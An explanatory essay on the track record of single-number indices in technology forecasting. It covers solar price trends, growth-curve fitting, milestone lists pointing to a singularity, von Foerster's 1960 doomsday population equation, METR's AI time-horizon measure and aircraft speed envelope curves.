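# The track record of single-number measures of technological progress in forecasting

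## What it means to forecast from a single number

A single-number measure of technological progress, or index, uses one figure per date or product to represent how far a technology, or technology as a whole, has advanced. Examples include the price of a watt of solar capacity and the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys. Forecasters plot an index against time, fit a line or curve, and extend it to estimate a future value or the date when the index will reach a chosen level. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The practice is still common. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 in 2040.

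### A line through solar prices

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and writer, worked through a typical case in *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, published in Scientific American in March 2011. He plotted a US government laboratory's record of solar module prices, which fell from $22 per watt in 1980 to under $3 when he wrote. He used a logarithmic axis, on which the step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $100. The points lay close to a straight line that fell 7% a year. Extending the line 20 years gave a price of just over 50 cents per watt.

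Modules made up about half the cost of an installed system, and Naam then assumed that the other half would keep falling at the same pace. On that assumption, solar electricity would match the average US retail price of 12 cents per kilowatt hour around 2020, and as early as 2015 in the sunniest places.

A single number can be used for two kinds of forecast. An index forecast predicts the future value of the index itself, such as the price of a solar module. An outcome forecast uses the index to predict a real event or effect, such as solar power becoming as cheap as power from the grid. The outcome forecast needs everything the index forecast needs, plus premises about how the index relates to the outcome.

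Naam (2015), in *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?*, checked both forecasts. His index forecast was off by a factor of four. It had put modules at just under $2 a watt in 2015, but they cost 50 cents, a level his line did not reach until around 2030. The premises connecting the two forecasts were also wrong: the cost of whole systems had not fallen as fast as the cost of modules, and solar had to beat the wholesale price of 6 to 7 cents, not 12. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, his outcome forecast, the date for the sunniest regions, was still about right. A developer had bid to supply solar power in New Mexico at what amounted to 6 cents without the tax credit, against 6.6 cents for new natural gas.

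A forecaster can also predict the index correctly and the outcome wrongly. Suppose, as an invented example, that dictation software makes 16 errors per hundred words in 2000 and that the error rate halves every three years. A forecaster extends the trend to one error per hundred words in 2012. Medical typists make about that many errors, so she also predicts that hospitals will stop employing typists that year. In 2012 the software makes exactly one error per hundred words, but hospitals still employ typists because the remaining errors fall mostly on drug names and doses and somebody has to check every letter. Her outcome forecast failed because the index counted all errors equally, while errors in drug names and doses matter more to hospitals.

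METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges a gap of this kind in its own index, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR says its tests cannot settle whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, because its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most work that lasts months requires collaboration.

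### What one figure gains and loses

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, state that a single number cannot capture the performance of a technology. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. They use a single number anyway, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, because it lets them compare products as different as beer and transistors. With one figure per year, a forecaster can also extend the series and check the forecast against later figures.

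A forecast from a single number depends heavily on which number is chosen, because that choice largely determines the slope of the trend. *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the power output of a silicon panel of fixed size, which roughly doubled in half a century. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the price per watt, which fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Both figures describe the same product over nearly the same period, but a forecaster who had picked the first would have expected very little from solar power.

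Some indices combine several measurements, so their builders must decide how much weight to give each one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index as its running example. That index scores countries on eight indicators, including patents per head, exports of advanced products, telephones, electricity and years of schooling, and its weights determine how much telephones count relative to patents. Its builders entered telephones and electricity as logarithms, so that each further increase adds less to the score. That is sensible, but a different choice would produce a different trend. The handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary figure captures something real and attracts policy makers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at the list of indicators because they find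 the weights arbitrary.

Forecasters have another reason to be careful with a single total, because it can rise in a straight line for years while the components driving it change, and an outcome usually depends on particular components.

### Three growth curves

To extend a series, a forecaster has to assume a shape. Three are common.

- **Exponential** growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate: y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value and k the growth rate. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line.
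- **Hyperbolic** growth has a rate that itself rises, in proportion to the size already reached: y(t) = C / (t* − t), where C is a constant. As t approaches the date t*, the value goes to infinity. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) gives a simple test for it: plot 1/y, and the points fall along a straight line.
- **Logistic** growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling L: y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−kt)), where a is a constant that fixes the starting point.

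In the table, all three curves start at 100 and initially grow 2% a year. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 10 | 121 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 157 | 165 | 200 |
| 40 | 197 | 223 | 500 |
| 49 | 221 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 331 | 739 | no value |

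After ten years the highest and lowest figures differ by about 3%, so nobody could tell the curves apart using measurements with 5% error. By year 49 the figures differ by a factor of more than 20.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the logistic curve is so hard to recognise in time. Its growth rate is k · (1 − y/L), where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the growth rate stays close to k and the curve is nearly exponential, so early data give a good estimate of k and almost no information about L. Sandberg and colleagues also construct a family of S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, even unlimited perfect data could not distinguish a low ceiling from one ten times higher.

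Exponential growth always ends eventually, which is a fair objection to an exponential forecast but does not show when the growth will end. People who fit S-curves to early data tend to place the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, attributes this partly to the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since kept predicting an imminent peak, and Sandberg and colleagues show that production rose past most of the predicted dates. They also cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

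AI researchers face the same ambiguity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curve shapes fit METR's time-horizon measurements equally well. The time horizon reaches 125 years in about July 2032 under exponential growth, in about December 2029 under one accelerating curve, and almost never under the S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and projected a plateau in the near future. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that METR's series was still on its exponential path when it ended in May 2026.

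### Doubling times

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k, where k is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. If the price of a watt falls 7% a year, as on Naam's line, the number of watts per dollar grows each year by a factor of 1/0.93, or about 1.075. Then k is about 0.0726, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0726, or about nine and a half years. A fall in price from $2 to 50 cents requires two doublings of watts per dollar, which would take about 19 years.

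The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the years and price series used. Farmer and Lafond found that solar module prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980, which implies that the price halves every six and a half years. Naam, looking back over 37 years from 2015, put the fall in module prices at 14% a year, which implies halving every four to five years.

A single doubling time also makes sense only for exponential growth, so reporting one for a series assumes that the series grows exponentially. The hyperbola in the table takes 25 years to double from 100 to 200, then 12.5 years to reach 400, then 6.25 years to reach 800.

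### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters can test a method by waiting to see how its forecasts turn out, but a hindcast is quicker. A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date, which the forecaster then checks against what followed. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on 53 technologies. Holding back the later data matters because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, as one of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tried did.

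The log error of a forecast is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual values. Naam's forecast for the 2015 module price was $2, and the actual price was 50 cents, so the log error is ln(2) − ln(0.5), or about 1.4. If he had forecast 12.5 cents, the log error would have been the same size with the opposite sign. In dollars, the first error is $1.50 and the second is 37.5 cents, although both forecasts are wrong by a factor of four.

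A log error means little without the lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it covers. Naam's forecast had a lead time of four years. Farmer and Lafond model a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of each year's cost equals the previous year's plus an average yearly change and a random shock. A shock that raises this year's cost, such as a shortage, also raises the starting point for every later year, so errors accumulate as the lead time grows, even if the forecaster has the average change exactly right.

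Finally, judging a forecast requires a benchmark, and two naive rules serve this purpose. "No change" repeats the latest value, and "the same growth as before" adds the average past growth to it for each year of lead time. *Some simple forecasting methods*, a textbook chapter, notes that such rules are sometimes the best available. In 2011 "no change" would have put the 2015 module price at a little under $3, nearly six times too high, so Naam's line beat it. But "no change" is easy to beat when a series has been falling for 30 years. "The same growth as before" is a harder test, and Naam's straight line is itself a version of that rule. He later called the 2011 model naive in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020), but noted that he had seen no forecast at the time that was more optimistic about falling costs.

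These methods suit index forecasts because researchers can test such forecasts against the index's past values hundreds of times. They can rarely do that with outcome forecasts, because the event happens once or not at all. The forecaster also has to define in advance what would count as the event. Naam did so with his 12-cent threshold, but later decided it was the wrong one.

### Ranking scales and interval scales

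Extending a line also assumes that equal steps on the vertical axis represent equal amounts. Finishing places in a race form a ranking scale, on which second is better than third but the gap may be a tenth of a second or a minute. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 15 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 25. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this distinction in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), using the hardness of minerals as his example of a ranking scale.

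If a measure only ranks machines, any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order is equally valid, so the trend in the scores can't be reliably extrapolated. For example, if a machine scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, the trend is a straight line and the next value is 5. If the scores are squared, the ranking stays the same, but the series becomes 1, 4, 9, 16 and accelerates. The ranking gives no basis for choosing between steady and accelerating progress.

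The requirement for logarithmic axes is stricter still. Stevens allows logarithms only on what he calls ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that "twice as much" has a meaning. Dollars per watt is a ratio scale, but Celsius is not. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A unit with a true zero, such as the minute, can still mislead when it stands in for something else. METR expresses the ability of AI models as a time horizon, measured in minutes of human work. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

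The indices used to forecast technology differ in how much they depend on judgement. Lists of milestones, from the first stone tools to the computer, depend on someone's opinion of what to include. Composite scores for aircraft and AI models start from measurements or test results, but people choose the components and a formula weights them. The AI time horizon is calculated by timing people at work and fitting a statistical curve, though experts estimated the times for 29% of METR's tasks. Economists calculate total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not account for, as a remainder from national accounts. World population is a count for recent decades and a scholar's estimate for antiquity. Computing power per dollar and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, are the closest to plain measurement.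 Even in hardware, the unit can change. Nagy and colleagues caution that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component once called a transistor.

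## Milestone lists and population curves that pointed to a singularity

A list of historical milestones becomes an index once somebody measures the gaps between them. A paradigm-shift chart plots the time between each major break in history and the next against how long ago the break happened. The first stone tools appeared about 2.2 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* emerged 1.6 million years later. The gap between the spread of writing and the Greek city-states was about 2,500 years, and the gap between the industrial revolution and the arrival of radio, cars and aircraft was 123 years. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

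The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil printed several of these charts in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. If the gaps between milestones keep shrinking along the line, the milestones eventually arrive almost at the same time. Kurzweil called that moment the singularity, when change becomes effectively unbounded. He placed it around 2045, based partly on other trends such as the growth of computing power. The data for one of his charts came from the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis, who had used them in 2002 to argue that change was about to slow down.

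### How 302 events became 28 milestones

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) described how he had compiled his milestone list and acknowledged its weaknesses. He used fifteen timelines, of which he considered twelve independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some events came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only one timeline, the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, ran from the Big Bang to the 20th century with dates throughout.

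The timelines named 302 events in all. He counted them in time bins that get wider further back in time, found that they clustered, and took the middle of each cluster as the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago, some 11 million years too late, because it shares a cluster with the first primates. Nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik make up a single milestone in 1950. The internet and the sequencing of the human genome make up the last one, in 1995.

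To put a number on each milestone, he reasoned that a milestone is more important the more complexity it adds to the world, and the longer things then stay as they are. Importance is therefore the complexity added, multiplied by the time to the next milestone. Rearranged, this gives the index:

ΔC = I / ΔT

Here ΔC is the complexity that a milestone adds, I its importance and ΔT the number of years to the next milestone. Because he had kept only events of the highest importance, he treated I as constant. The units are arbitrary, and his figures correspond to I = 1. This gives a ΔC of 1/123, or 0.008, for the industrial revolution and 1/45, or 0.022, for the 1950 cluster.

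With I held constant, the index is the reciprocal of the gap between two dates, whatever the milestones were, so any decision about which events to lump together directly changes the result. If he had treated the atomic bomb (1945), the transistor (1947) and the structure of DNA (1953) as three separate milestones, the bomb would score 1/2 and the transistor 1/6, which is 23 and 8 times the score of the whole cluster.

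### Two forecasts from the same list

Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compared two extrapolations of milestone complexity, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of yearly growth in a logistic process. That growth is small at first, largest at the midpoint and small again near the ceiling. He fitted both curves against each milestone's place in the list rather than its date. A complexity forecast converts into a date because the reciprocal of a milestone's score is the number of years until the next milestone. For example, the logistic fit gives milestone 29 a score of 0.0223, which puts milestone 30 about 45 years later.

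| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous gap. Infinitely many milestones would therefore fit into a finite time. Modis calculated that, on this fit, a milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

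The choice between a singularity and a slowdown rested largely on one data point, the 1950 cluster. By his own account, the two curves fit the rest of the data about equally well, but this most recent point lies below the exponential. The exponential's value there is about 0.035, which corresponds to a gap of 29 years and puts the next milestone in 1979. Apple launched the Apple II in 1977 and IBM its personal computer in 1981. Adding the personal computer to the list would have put the last point almost exactly on the exponential, the curve that pointed to a singularity.

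### What came of the forecasts

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) reported that three milestones predicted by the exponential curve were overdue. In the paper based on his 2021 talk, he raised the count to five, all of them missing. He wrote that there had been many small advances but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He took this as confirmation of the logistic curve, and suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

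He revised this in Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, where he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That made the gap after 1995 28 years. The exponential fit had predicted 14 years and the logistic fit 38, so the logistic was somewhat closer. The exponential fit also predicted four more milestones by 2021, and he found no sign of them.

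This score is fair only if one accepts Modis's judgment, because he drew up the list, made the forecast and decided whether a milestone had occurred. Someone who favoured the exponential could have counted the smartphone (2007) and CRISPR gene editing (2012) as milestones and concluded that the curve was roughly on schedule. To his credit, Modis had named AI as a candidate before 2023, but his criteria also changed. In 2012 he described someone's suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list and doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. The last entry on his 2025 list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

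The 2025 paper starts from a new list of 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. Modis distilled the list from 128 events, which came mostly from Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, his own work with a colleague, and ChatGPT, which supplied 25 that he checked and edited. The new logistic fit puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. The simplest possible rule, adding the last gap of 28 years to 2023, gives 2051, within the same range.

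The two results agree because the fitted bell curve is almost flat at that point. Its peak falls at position 13.75 on a list that ends at 14. The earlier fit put the peak in the mid-1990s, when its last milestone occurred. That peak should have been decades in the past, but it moved forward with the data, much as Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters keep predicting an oil peak just ahead. The method may well place the moment of greatest change in the present whenever anybody applies it.

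### Why recent events crowd any such list

People know more about recent events than distant ones, and more of the distant ones are forgotten over time. Modis raised this problem with his own work in 2012, over the objections of the book's editor, and conceded that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. In 2025 he answered that if only a handful of the most important milestones are selected, their importance should last. He added that his forecasts depend mostly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for historians to have forgotten anything so large.

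The answer is reasonable about forgetting, but the bell curve has three adjustable constants, so if six points largely determine the fit, a close fit is not much evidence for the curve. The answer also does not address the other half of the problem, which is how finely a compiler divides up the recent past. Few people would list the separate improvements to Stone Age axes, while the transistor and the internet get an entry each.

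Choosing milestones more densely toward the present can produce a singularity by itself. In a made-up example, a historian in 1900 wants a few events from every era and chooses ones that happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years earlier. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, each half the one before, so the dates converge on 1900. A historian who chooses events the same way in 2000 finds a singularity in 2000. Neither has learned anything about the pace of change, because this way of choosing events always puts the singularity at the date of writing.

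### Population as a stand-in for technology

Using world population avoids the problem of choosing milestones, because population is a quantity that can be estimated. It can stand in for technology because, for most of history, better tools fed more people, who in turn produced more tools. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, turned this idea into an equation.

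Von Foerster and his co-authors began with the ordinary model of a population N, in which growth per year equals a·N, where a is births minus deaths per head. If a is constant, growth is exponential. For animals, a usually falls as numbers rise and competition gets worse. This gives a logistic curve, which biologists had found for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans differ because they communicate and can form coalitions, that a coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better. So they made a increase with population, in proportion to N raised to the power 1/k. The solution is N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, which is the hyperbola of the previous section if k is 1.

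They fitted K, k and t₀ to 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical deviation was about 7%. The date t₀ at which N becomes infinite, which they named doomsday, came out as 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way.

They also took the fit as evidence that people had always developed the means to feed themselves in time, since population had stayed close to the curve over two thousand years and several technological revolutions. They expected this principle of "adequate technology" to hold for at least three more generations, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

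Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot supported their forecast with something like a set of hindcasts. They reported that, using the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these hindcasts compare earlier estimates of t₀, the doomsday date, with the 1960 estimate. They show that the estimate was settling down, not that it was right, since no event had yet occurred to check it against. The three also acknowledged that the curve fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

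### How long the equation held

The table compares the population given by the equation with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except the last, which is the current figure from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Year | Equation | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
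| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | |

The doomsday equation forecast its index, world population, well for more than thirty years. *Science* printed follow-ups titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), both collected on Stuart Umpleby's website. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) notes that population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the forecast began to go wrong in about 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

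The curve's population totals stayed close to the real ones because its errors in the growth rate offset each other. The curve began about 7% too low, and in 1960 it implied growth of only 1.5% a year, when population was growing at nearly 2%. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell, while the curve's growth rate kept rising and passed 2% in the late 1970s. The real population therefore pulled further ahead at first, and the curve caught up in the mid-1990s. A hyperbola implies a particular path for the growth rate, and anyone who checked that rate would have seen the break some fifteen years earlier than someone who checked the total.

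A forecaster in 1960 would have done better to assume that world population would keep growing at the rate of the previous decade than to extrapolate two thousand years of acceleration. Population rose by 20% in the 1950s, from about 2.5 to 3.0 billion. Repeating that 20% every decade gives 6.2 billion for 2000 and 9.0 billion for 2020. The actual figures were 6.1 and 7.8 billion.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the equation had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Even if t₀ is moved to 2032, the latest date in its stated error range, the equation gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual number.

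### A joke and a warning

The paper's date for an infinite population, Friday, 13 November 2026, passed without incident. Its defenders usually reply that nobody meant the prediction literally, which is certainly true of the date. Von Foerster was born on 13 November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke. Time magazine's report on the paper already said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek way of arguing that a model with fixed constants is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

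The text largely supports Rocha's view. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and its closing pages propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Shendruk points out that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The forecast thus failed because of the same fall in the birth rate that the text had proposed, although the fall came about mostly without a control mechanism. Modis attributes it mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise more children, and notes that only China imposed nationwide birth control by law.

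Although the choice of day was a joke, the fit, the error bars and the stated confidence in "adequate technology" were serious. Anyone who used the curve to plan for 2020 would have planned for about three times as many people as there were.

After the break, population also stopped being a useful measure of technology, and even a perfect population forecast would have been a poor guide to technological progress. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains the hyperbola as a loop in which people produce technology and technology supports more people. The second half of the loop failed in the 1960s, when population growth slowed while technology kept advancing. Alexander adds that machinery had partly made up for slower population growth since the industrial revolution, and that AI might restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

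### Three curves that end near 2027

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of very long-run history, noticed that the milestone lists and the population curve lead to nearly the same date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the list that Kurzweil had borrowed from Modis and replaced each gap by its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year. He fitted a hyperbola by least squares and got

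y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is milestones per year. The equation gives one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had compiled it without knowing of Modis's and from entirely different sources, and got 2027. Von Foerster's curve also gives 2027.

Korotayev faulted Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential when it is hyperbolic. Both descriptions are correct, because the index grows exponentially when plotted against milestone number and hyperbolically when plotted against calendar date. This happens because each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time left before the singularity date. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 means each gap is just under half of the time left to 2029.

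He was impressed by the closeness of the fits, which explain 99.9% of the variation for both lists. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gaps range from 6 billion years down to 45 years, and errors of about 20% barely lower it over so wide a range. The date of the singularity is much less certain. Applying the constant of 2.054 to one gap at a time gives 2411 from the gap after the fall of Rome, 2110 from the Renaissance, 2030 from the industrial revolution, 2003 from modern physics and 2042 from the 1950 cluster. The exponential fit to the same list gave about 2022.

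The agreement between two independent compilers is better evidence because one man's quirks can't explain it, though it could still come from a habit they share. Modis and Panov published within about a year of each other, ended their lists in the 1990s, and chose events at intervals that shrink towards the present, as in the example of the historian in 1900. Lists made that way will converge on a date not far from their own publication. Panov's original calculation, which used a different method, gave 2004. Korotayev saw "a very high degree of coincidence" in the match with the population date.

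He doesn't expect a singularity in 2027 or 2029. Since population left the hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the curve's final date, he reads such dates as a sign that acceleration is about to turn into deceleration, and he thinks this turn has already begun for technology too. He dates population's departure earlier than MacEachern does because his slightly different constants put the curve above the actual figures sooner. His reading is sensible but gives little basis for a forecast, because the hyperbola doesn't show how long before its final date growth will leave it.

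### World output

World economic output is a broader index than population because it also reflects how much each person produces, but hyperbolas fitted to it have forecast no better. Korotayev and his colleagues had earlier fitted one to long-run estimates of world output and found a singularity in 2005, the date Rein Taagepera had reached in 1976 with the figures then available. By 2005 the world economy was growing at a few per cent a year.

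David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version in 2020. Earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, and random shocks such as plagues or wars carry forward into later output. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of a single date. Fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, it gave a median date of 2047 for the explosion.

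Much of the evidence behind that date is weak, even though the series is long. Nobody kept national accounts in antiquity, so the early figures are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. Most of the output curve therefore follows the population curve and shares its uncertainty. The recent figures are far better, and they show the world economy's growth slowing from roughly 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. In a model where growth tends to accelerate, this slowdown can only be chance, whereas falling birth rates offer a cause. Roodman treated the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model left something out, and showed that once natural resources can run down, the same kind of feedback can end in collapse as well as explosive growth.

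## Speed curves and composite scores for aircraft

In 1953, the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time and drew an accelerating curve. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, explained how to build such a chart in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). A person runs at about 10 mph and a horse at about 30. The top speed of trains rose from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and that of aircraft rose from 30 mph in 1903 to 500 mph in the late 1930s and the speed of sound in 1947.

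According to Stine, Air Force officers extended this curve and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, keeps an object circling the Earth, and escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, lets it leave for good. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

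Expert opinion was much further off, even after Sputnik. The introduction to Stine's essay collects some of the forecasts. I. M. Levitt, the director of a planetarium, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. Look magazine pooled scientists' opinions at the start of 1958 and put the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. By January 1960, after two years of launches, Look had moved its date for the first person in orbit to the end of 1961 and its date for the Moon to 1967–1969, and both were right.

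The Air Force forecast had an advantage that most outcome forecasts lack. An object moving at orbital velocity above the atmosphere is a satellite, so physics alone determined what speed the curve had to reach for the event to occur.

The date depended on which vehicles the officers counted. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on technological trends, uses only aircraft records, from 37 mph for the Wright brothers in 1905 to 755 mph for the F-100 fighter in 1953. An exponential through those two points doubles every 11 years and reaches orbital velocity around 2003. A forecaster who also counted unpiloted rockets, such as the American WAC Corporal, which flew at 5,150 mph in 1949, would have got about 1960. Stine's account includes unpiloted vehicles, so a date near 1957 is plausible. But he wrote it four years after Sputnik, and it does not indicate how confident the officers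 were in 1953.

### When the speed curve levelled off

Stine extended the speed curve in 1961. It bent upward even on a logarithmic axis, so he expected it to go to infinity, and he calculated that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982. He admitted that he had no idea what kind of machine could go that fast, but he concluded from the curve that someone would soon make the necessary breakthrough. From other curves, he predicted that by 1981 each person would command as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

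The top speed of crewed vehicles has barely risen since 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph on their way back from the Moon. The X-15 rocket plane set the record for piloted aircraft, 4,520 mph, in 1967. Fighter speeds levelled off earlier. *A Troubling Past*, a history of how the Air Force bought its fighters, describes their speed almost tripling in little more than a decade, from 550 mph to nearly 1,500. By the end of 1958, designers had settled the basic speed and altitude of the modern fighter. Airliners today cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707, which entered service that year.

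George Whitesides, then the chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, later plotted the whole history of vehicle speeds on a logarithmic chart, which showed a steady rise over about two centuries and then a plateau. According to The Technium, he noted that if the tenfold increases resumed, a vehicle would reach the speed of light by 2060.

The speed curve levels off only if it leaves out some spacecraft. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024 by falling towards the Sun. A curve that includes the probe still rises steeply, but it is useless for forecasting how fast people will travel.

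### Envelope curves

No single vehicle followed the Air Force curve. Stine pointed out that each new kind of transport got faster quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, and that the next kind, based on a different principle, exceeded that limit. Forecasters call the line over the tops of these successive S-curves an envelope curve.

An envelope can keep rising even if each technology beneath it stops improving early in its life, because new technologies supply the growth. If each new technology has a ceiling r times as high as the last, and one arrives every T years, the envelope grows at a rate of ln r / T. If the ceiling rises tenfold every 50 years, for example, the envelope grows 4.6% a year.

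This also makes an envelope harder to extend than an ordinary trend. A forecaster can study propellers to predict the speed of propeller aircraft, but extending the envelope means predicting an invention that nobody has made yet. The past steps are also uneven. Top speed rose about fourfold from horses to trains, and again from trains to the propeller aircraft of the 1930s, but about 50-fold from those aircraft to Moon rockets. Three steps of such different sizes provide very little evidence about whether there will be a fourth or how large it would be.

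Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, an extract from his book on accelerating technology, thought Stine's curves meant nothing because they joined four or five unrelated histories. He compared them to sports records, which keep improving although nobody expects a runner to cover a mile in a tenth of a second. Nor can any vehicle exceed the speed of light, though the curve shows this happening in 1982.

The usual defence of envelope curves is that trends have inertia. Robert Ayres, who had defended the method in his earlier work, argued in *Turning Point* (2006) that the economy has a lot of momentum, so the future is more likely than not to continue past trends. That is a reasonable default for the next few years, so it supports a forecast of orbital velocity four years ahead much better than one of near-infinite speed 21 years ahead.

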